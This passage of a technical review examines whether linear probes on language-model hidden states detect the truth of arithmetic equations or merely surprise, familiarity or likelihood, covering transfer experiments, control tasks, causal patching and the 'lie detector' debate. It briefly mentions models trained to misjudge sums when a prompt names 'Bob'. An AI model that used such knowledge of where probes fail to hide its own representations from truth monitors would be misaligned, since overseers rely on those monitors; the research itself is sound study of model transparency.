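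"Orthogonal" is also a strong word for a cosine below 0.5. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of this model would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a value of 0.3 would be far from chance. Noise can also make directions look less alike than they are. Armstrong and colleagues estimated each direction from fifty examples, and found cosines below 0.15 between directions for science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions in two models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their figures for signal and noise imply that two independent estimates of the same direction in the smaller model would have a cosine of at most about 0.4.

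### Both kinds at once

Ying and colleagues propose that models have both general and specific truth directions. They trained probes on five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data together worked on everything, including those answers.

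They also argue that ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong measure of whether two probes agree, and propose this one:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

The weights of the two probes are w_A and w_B, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much the hidden states vary in each direction. Directions in which they barely vary have little effect on the weighted cosine. For example, if the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But if the two entries of the hidden state are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because both probes' scores depend mainly on the first entry.

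The weighted cosine predicted transfer across pairs of datasets with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. (R² is the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight-line prediction accounts for.) The high R² follows partly from the definition, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe works on those statements and the other gives nearly the same scores, the second must work too. The result still shows that low ordinary cosines, like those in the experiments on separate tasks, are poor evidence against a shared direction.

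Ying and colleagues looked for both kinds of direction. They first extracted directions that work across all their datasets and removed them from the hidden states, then removed directions that only some datasets share. New probes could still separate true from false statements within a single dataset, but performed close to chance on the other datasets.

This experiment gives good evidence that specific directions exist. The general ones are harder to interpret, because a probe trained on several types of statement can succeed by adding up separate directions. Suppose that true and false factual statements separate only along u, that true and false equations separate only along v, and that each type stays constant along the other's direction. A probe with weights u + v then works for both, even though the model represents the truth of each type separately. Ying and colleagues raise this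 possibility themselves. Pushing the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the specific directions usually slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, but pushing them along the general direction reduced it.

A probe trained on one type of statement and tested on another can't succeed by learning a separate direction for each type, since it has no examples of the second type to learn from. The score of 0.96 for a probe trained on one-operation equations and tested on facts is therefore better evidence of a shared component than a high score after joint training. However, that score comes from one layer of one model, and the five truth types include no separate arithmetic set. The logical statements include comparisons such as "99 < 100", and the definitional statements include "A triangle has three sides", but neither set gives a score for equations.

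### Could equations acquire a truth direction the way facts do?

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest a reason why training might produce a shared direction, which would make one more plausible. True statements tend to occur together, as do false ones, so a model benefits from tracking truth. Their toy model is trained on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random.

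If the first attribute is wrong, the model should spread its bets on the second. With very many possible attributes, knowing which case applies reduces the average prediction error by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is one bit when half the sequences are true but only about 0.14 bits when 98% are.

In the step that matters for equations, the toy model recalls the correct attribute and subtracts the stated one. If the two match, they cancel out; otherwise, both remain. As an earlier section showed, a linear probe can't detect a match from separate copies of two results. The toy model solves this problem by rescaling each vector to a fixed length, a standard operation in language models called *normalisation*.

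Suppose a hidden state has three entries: one that is always 1, one for the number 52 and one for 54. The correct result of a sum adds 1 to its entry, and the stated result subtracts 1 from its entry. For "37 + 15 = 52", these cancel and leave (1, 0, 0). For "37 + 15 = 54", the state is (1, 1, −1), which has length √3. After both states are rescaled to length 1, the first entry is 1 for the true equation and about 0.58 for the false one, so a linear probe can distinguish them using that entry alone.

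The account partly fits equations. The cancellation would also work with a result that the model calculates rather than remembers, such as 52, provided that the model represents it in the same form as the stated number. Since the calculation takes many layers, the truth direction should appear later for equations than for facts, and it does. The toy model also looks up the subject from the attribute, which is impossible for sums because many different pairs add up to 52, but it can work without that step. In the simplest version of the toy model, the attributes have entirely separate codes, whereas real models give similar numbers similar codes. The codes for 52 and 54 might therefore partly cancel in a real model, which would make near misses harder to detect than large errors.

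The incentive for a model to use a shared truth direction is less certain. Ravfogel and colleagues support it with news articles in which annotators labeled whether events happened. Two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" in 0.09% of cases, about twice as often as expected by chance. This is indirect evidence about false statements, because the label can also apply to an event that the article correctly reports as not having happened. The articles also include no sums. Wrong sums may well appear together in text, for instance in a pupil's homework, but if they appear only with other wrong sums, a model could use a separate direction for arithmetic. A shared direction would help if pages with wrong sums also tended to contain factual errors.

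The clustering may not be necessary. In a simplified version of the toy model, true and false sequences became separable even when all the training data was true. This would fit equations, since most equations in ordinary text are presumably correct. But when the researchers also let the model learn which tokens to attend to, it stopped attending to the earlier tokens and could no longer handle false sequences.

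### From digits to words and code

A probe trained on "37 + 15 = 52" might also fail on "Thirty-seven plus fifteen is fifty-two", which states the same fact in another notation. In the most relevant experiments, Naganna and colleagues found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer and fell when the researchers included more, so the models seem to use a core set of neurons for all three formats and other neurons for specific formats. In Llama 3 8B, linear probes could read the answer at the last token from about the same layer in all three formats.

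These findings concern how a model produces an answer. If the model represents the correct result the same way in every notation, one part of checking a statement should carry over, but the model must also represent the stated result in a matching way. The number 52 is a single token in these models, while "fifty-two" takes several. Naganna and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each format, so the similar timing doesn't show that a probe for one format would work on another. A direct test would be to train a truth probe on equations in digits and apply it, without retraining, to the same equations in words.

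Code needs more care, because a false comparison in a program isn't necessarily a false statement. In Python, "37 + 15 == 54" evaluates to False, and programs contain many comparisons that are supposed to come out false. "assert 37 + 15 == 54" is closer to a claim, since the program stops with an error if the comparison is false. Translating division into code can even change the label, since "10 / 3 = 3" is false on paper but "10 // 3 == 3" is true in Python, where the double slash discards the remainder.

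## What a successful or failed probe can and cannot show

A model that can add predicts 52 after "37 + 15 =". If the text has 54 instead, the statement is false and its answer also differs from the model's prediction. Because this is true of any sum the model can do, a truth probe that scores well on such sums may only be detecting whether the stated answer was the one the model predicted.

The surprise of a token is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave the token before reading it. If a model gives 52 a probability of 0.95 and 54 a probability of 0.01, their surprises are 0.05 and 4.6. A probe that read surprise perfectly would have an AUROC of 1.0 on the sums the model can do. Swapping answers between equations defeats probes that rely on each number separately, but it doesn't rule out surprise, which depends on the whole equation. Using long numbers doesn't rule it out either,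 since a model that gives 858561 a high probability after "482913 + 375648 =" must have calculated the sum. A probe that reads surprise is therefore still evidence that the model can add, but not that it represents truth.

Hidden states seem to contain information about how probable a text is. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear formula can recover a text's log-probability moderately well from the last token's hidden state. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes separate probes for the surprise of the current token and the surprise of the previous one. The second probe matters most at the full stop after an equation, because the surprising number is the previous token.

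In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, truth and surprise are hard to tell apart even in principle. When the stated attribute matches the recalled one, the text is both true and expected. The cancellation and rescaling that make true text separable from false text also make the next prediction more confident.

### Making a false answer likely

To separate truth from surprise, researchers need false statements that the model expects and true ones that it doesn't. Here are some candidates.

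| Statement | Truth | Does the model expect the last number? |
|---|---|---|
| 37 + 15 = 52 | true | yes |
| 37 + 15 = 54 | false | no |
| 37 + 15 = 53, after several sums that are all one too high | false | yes, if it picks up the pattern |
| 37 + 15 = 52, after the same sums | true | no, if it picks up the pattern |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | false | probably more than in "2 + 2 = 6" |
| 37 + 15 ≠ 52 | false | probably |
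| 37 + 15 ≠ 54 | true | probably less |

A context of wrong sums is the most direct test, because a researcher can measure the probabilities of 52 and 53 to confirm that the context worked. The context must change what the model predicts without changing what is true. "In base eight" would be a bad choice, since it makes "7 + 5 = 14" both likely and true. Even a run of wrong sums is a little ambiguous, because a reader could take it as a new definition of "+". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) deals with a similar problem for probes on statements that follow a premise. One of its error scores assumes the model should accept the premise as true, and another assumes the model should rely on its own judgment of the premise.

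The closest published experiment uses yes/no questions. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then preceded new questions with a short conversation in which the user announced "opposite day" and the model gave two wrong answers. After this conversation, the probe ranked wrong answers above right ones. A probe for surprise, or for whichever answer the instructions call for, would do the same.

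When Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, they found a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers with or without the instruction. Some information about the facts therefore remains even when the context makes the wrong answer likely. But in role-play conversations about the model's consciousness or about chakras, this direction also reversed for questions on the conversation's topic, while basic science questions kept roughly their original scores. A run of wrong sums is on the same topic as the equations being tested, so the equations might well behave like the questions that reversed.

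Mallen and Belrose trained models to misjudge sums when the prompt named "Bob". This separates an equation's truth from the model's verdict on it, but not from the probability the model assigned to the stated answer. In the prompts where the name came after the equation, the name can't have affected that probability, because the model attends only to earlier text when it processes the equation. A probe that read the probability would have scored just as well with Bob as with Alice.

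A probe might instead detect familiar strings. Familiar falsehoods such as "2 + 2 = 5", a slogan from Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, could test this. A probe that detects familiarity should score "2 + 2 = 5" above "2 + 2 = 6" and "3 + 1 = 5", which are just as false but much rarer. There seems to be no published result for a truth probe on "2 + 2 = 5". It would also be only one example, and a model may still strongly expect a 4 after "2 + 2 =".

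Negated factual statements help distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for surprise, because negation reverses the link between truth and likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns France a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. If "≠" has the same effect, a probe for surprise will rank false negated equations as truer than true ones. Poulis and colleagues test negated facts but no negated equations.

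The closest substitute involving numbers is the pair of comparisons "larger than" and "smaller than". Garg trained a classifier on the words alone to judge the "larger" statements, then tested it on the "smaller" ones. Its accuracy was 0.00, because the words that indicate a true statement in the first set indicate a false one in the second. On the same test, Marks and Tegmark's probes had accuracies of 0.07 in LLaMA-2-13B and 0.55 in LLaMA-2-70B. The 0.55 is far better than wording alone would give, but only slightly better than guessing.

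### What the evidence on likelihood shows so far

Marks and Tegmark also tested for likelihood directly, with a dataset of 10,000 texts that state no facts. Each text ends in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, according to LLaMA-13B, so a probe trained on them can only learn likelihood. The probe did well on Spanish translations, where true statements are nearly always more probable than false ones. It did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and log-probability are negatively correlated. The correlation is −0.89 for negated translations. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility. This is a fair conclusion for facts, but they did not apply the probe to equations.

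*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same likelihood data to train two kinds of probe on layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes built from vectors that describe how the multilayer perceptron responds to its input transferred better to the truth datasets. The paper interprets this as evidence that these vectors capture the production of truthful statements. The result could also mean that a good plausibility detector does well on many truth datasets.

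For equations, the best evidence is still that Poulis and colleagues' one-operation probe transfers to facts with "not". This counts against the probe detecting surprise, but only if Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigns probabilities to such sentences much as LLaMA-2-70B does. The result also comes from only one layer of one model.

Comparing a probe with the log-probability of the answer could also help show what the probe detects. Armstrong and colleagues report that their direction for correct answers has an AUROC of 0.693, well above that of the log-probability. On easy sums this comparison would be uninformative, because the log-probability alone would score close to 1.0. It would be informative on sums that the model gets wrong. If Gemma 2 2B answers a sum with 470 when the correct result is 570, it gives the false statement a higher probability than the true one. A probe that still scored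 the true statement higher would be detecting something other than probability. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model may not represent the correct result at all.

### Why a failed probe may miss what is there

A probe can also fail because the text is unlikely. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered factual statements and question–answer pairs with typos, translations and unusual word order, then trained new probes on the altered text. They measured how unusual the text was by its *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average surprise per token. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear probe's AUROC started at 0.96 or higher on simple statements and fell as perplexity rose. The decline remained for one set of exam questions when they included only those the model answers correctly. They did not test equations, but a model that is less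 accurate on sums written without spaces may also represent less clearly whether those sums are true.

In a single-author preprint from late 2026, Merin shows that a probe can miss even a digit copied straight from the question. The experiment used two models from the Ouro family, which run the same layers up to four times, and two ordinary Qwen2.5 models. Merin made ten versions of each word problem, differing only in the last digit of one number, and tested whether a probe could read that digit at the last token of the prompt. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

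The standard probe sees one prompt at a time. The minimal-pair probe is the same kind of classifier, but it works on hidden states from which Merin has subtracted the average of the ten versions. If the hidden state for question q with digit d is roughly

h(q, d) = c(q) + s(d)

then the subtraction removes c(q), which depends on the question, and leaves only s(d) minus its average. In the smaller Ouro model, changing the digit moved the hidden state only 5% to 7% as much as changing the question, so c(q) can easily hide s(d) from a standard probe.

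| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.72–0.92 (average 0.79) | 0.14–0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.75–0.98 (average 0.88) | 0.12–0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58–0.99 (average 0.85) | 0.13–0.27 |

More training data helped only partly, and the best single-prompt probe reached 0.52 after training on about 45,000 questions. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent something. The minimal-pair probe can't replace the standard one in practice, though, because it needs all ten versions of a question.

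Equations in a fixed format suffer much less from this problem. The standard probe read both operands of Merin's bare additions almost perfectly because those prompts differ only in their numbers. One-operation equations are similar. Equations with two or three operations vary more because their operations and brackets also change, which may be another reason probes do badly on them.

### Copied, mixed, computed or used

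As with carries, a probe that seems to read a computed value may only be reading the inputs. Every token that Merin varied left a readable trace at the end of the prompt, including a number and a colour in an irrelevant sentence about park benches. Merin therefore puts a candidate value through a series of tests.

Take the word problem "Maya has a stickers. Her friend gives her b more. She then uses c." The answer is a + b − c, and the model never writes a + b. Suppose a probe can read a + b from the hidden state.

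The test for copies compares this probe with a second probe that receives only the separate digits of the inputs. Copies could explain accuracy only up to the level the second probe reaches. If the first probe does better, the model must have combined a and b in some way, though not necessarily by adding them.

The next test adds a twin version of the problem in which the friend takes b stickers away, so the intermediate value is a − b instead of a + b. A model that performs the calculation should represent a + b more strongly in the original version and a − b more strongly in the twin, while a model that only mixes its inputs should show no such change. Merin first removes the parts of the hidden state that copies of the inputs or the final answer can explain, then measures how much of the remaining variation each value accounts for. In Ouro-1.4B, the shares were as follows.

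| Version of the problem | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Friend gives b | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Friend takes b | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The correct value leads by 0.002 in the first row and by 0.007 in the second, an average of 0.0045. Averaging the two leads cancels any constant preference for sums or differences. The correct values account for 0.007 on average, so the ratio of the average lead to that figure is about 0.64 (Merin reports 0.63 from unrounded figures).

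To see how high a ratio mixing alone could produce, Merin simulated 420 sets of hidden states that contained copies of the inputs and a generic mixture of them, but no term for a + b or a − b. The largest ratio among them was 0.19, and Merin set the threshold at 0.30. Ouro-1.4B's ratio of 0.63 exceeds that, so the model seems to represent something that depends on the operation. This doesn't prove that it first computed a + b, because a + b is also the final answer with c added back. The signal is also tiny, at less than 1% of the remaining variation.

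To test whether the model uses the value, Merin replaced the part of the hidden state that represents a + b with the corresponding part from another problem. This changed the answer as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random part of the same size. Merin regards the question as unresolved.

The same method gave a clear result on a task with no arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B completed sentences about the capital of the country where a given city is located, without naming the country. The country was readable at both the city's name and the last token of the prompt, but the model used it only at the city's name. Replacing the country's representation there with another country's changed the answer to that country's capital in 79% of pairs. At the last token, a simple classifier could identify the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the country's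 representation changed nothing, and neither did replacing the whole hidden state in layers 12 to 20.

An intervention can make a representation look more influential than it is if it also moves a copy of an input. In a two-step arithmetic task, replacing the directions for an intermediate result seemed to change what Qwen2.5-7B later wrote for that result in 30% of pairs. After Merin removed the copied digit from the replacement, this dropped to 2%.

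Merin did not apply these tests to true and false statements, but most of them would carry over. Swapping answers already deals with separate copies. To test the operation, a researcher could use four equations with the same operands:

- 9 + 4 = 13 and 9 − 4 = 5, which are true.
- 9 + 4 = 5 and 9 − 4 = 13, which are false.

Each operator and each answer appears once in a true equation and once in a false one. A probe could still succeed on these four equations by memorising which answer goes with which operator, so the test equations need new operands and varied answers.

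### Giving the probe a task with no right answer

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, help check whether a probe has learned the task by itself. Researchers train the same probe on meaningless labels. If it does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

Shuffling the true and false labels of equations at random is only a partial control. It shows how easily the probe can memorise its training set, but the probe's score on new equations will be close to 0.5 however powerful it is, because random labels contain no pattern that applies to new equations. A harder control could replace addition with a table that assigns a random digit to each of the 100 pairs of last digits, for example 9 to the pair 7 and 5. An equation would then count as "true" if its stated answer ends in the assigned digit, so "37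 + 15 = 59" would count as true. With 700 training equations, each pair would appear about seven times.

If a hypothetical probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on real truth and 0.60 on the arbitrary table, most of its success would be due to the model. Scores of 0.95 and 0.93 would suggest that the hidden states mix the inputs so richly that the probe can learn almost any rule. Merin found that a probe could read arbitrary functions of two operands from Qwen2.5-7B, so the second outcome is a real possibility.

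*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of two-digit addition and multiplication in three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, points out that a single direction can carry several features. A probe may find a direction that the model uses, one that it doesn't use, or one that several concepts share. Control tasks can't distinguish these cases, because they test the probe rather than the model's use of the direction.

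### When a part looks established but doesn't transfer

Even several kinds of causal evidence may not be enough. In a preprint from June 2026, Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined attention heads that seemed to have a clear role in arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates or clock times. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all instruction-tuned. Quirke asked four things about a head:

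1. Does switching it off harm the task?
2. Can a probe read the type of task from it?
3. Does restoring its original activation repair the harm?
4. Does moving its activation into another prompt make the model perform the first prompt's operation?

One head in Qwen did well on the first three for sums and differences of clock times. Restoring its activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which made the answer to the addition about 3.4 times as likely. But a control patch that kept the operation the same made that answer about 3.8 times as likely, so the head seems to have carried general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

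None of the heads that Quirke tested transferred an operation cleanly. The full test covered only attention heads, in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, so another part of the model could still carry the operation. There is also limited evidence that the method would detect such a part. It worked on a known signal when the prompt left the task open, but not when that signal had to override an explicit instruction. In a small model trained for the purpose, an override succeeded in one of three training runs, and the other two were inconclusive.

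Quirke also tested a direction in Qwen that separated expressions like (a + b) × c from those like (a − b) × c. A probe could easily identify the inner operation, but pushing the hidden state along this direction never produced the answer for the other operation in 32 attempts each way. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 11%.

Most existing tests of truth directions push hidden states along a direction and check whether the model's verdict changes. A changed verdict isn't enough to identify what the direction represents. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark pushed the hidden states of false translations along a direction learned only from likely and unlikely text. On their scale, where 1 is a complete reversal of the verdict, the effect was 0.70, compared with 0.26 for the direction learned from both sets of number comparisons. Truth and likelihood nearly coincide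 for translations, which may explain the result, but Marks and Tegmark list the result among the questions they couldn't answer. A causal test on equations would also need a likelihood direction as a control, and statements on which truth and likelihood disagree.

### Does a truth direction amount to a belief?

*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) argues that a direction might pass all these tests and still not be the model's belief about what is true. People can only train probes on statements they can label with confidence. On such statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify" or "true and free of negation". A probe for any of these would do equally well on the training data, but could fail on the statements whose truth people most want to know.

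In experiments on LLaMA 30B, probes that did well on ordinary factual statements mostly did worse than chance on versions with "not". Adding other negated statements to the training data did not fix the problem.

Training without truth labels doesn't escape the objection. One such method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs made of a statement and its negation. It looks for a probe whose two probabilities add up to 1 and are far apart. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. They also point out that many properties satisfy the same condition. For any property Q,

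P(true and Q) + P(false or not Q) = 1

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" is as consistent as a probe for truth.

Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple statements can't distinguish truth from related features such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". For the experimental problems, they propose better training data, since probes trained on statements together with their opposites generalised better. Readers of Levinstein and Herrmann's post also objected that the experiments used only layers close to the output. One reader reported that the best truth probe for Llama 3.3 70B was at layer 22 of 80. The same reader recommended averaging the probe's scores over all tokens, but this would be a mistake for equations, because "37 + 15 =" is not yet true or false.

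Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs, which they consider mostly an empirical question. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict text has no use for truth. An investor who cares only about profit, they say, still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make money.

Arithmetic rules out some of the properties a probe might detect instead of truth. People hold no common belief about whether 482913 + 375648 is 858561, so a probe that separates such statements can't be detecting common belief. Other properties remain possible because every true sum is also easy to verify, the usual datasets contain no negation, and the true answer is the one a competent model expects. Knowing for certain which equations are true therefore doesn't establish which of these properties the model represents.

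Arithmetic statements make it easy to test whether a probe's scores are consistent with one another, as beliefs should be. If a model represents "37 + 15 = 52" as true, it should also represent "15 + 37 = 52", "52 − 15 = 37" and "37 + 15 > 48" as true, and "37 + 15 > 56" as false. A program can generate and label thousands of such groups. The inequalities are especially useful because many different numbers could follow "37 + 15 >", so a probe that detected surprise instead of truth would have much less information for separating true statements from false ones.
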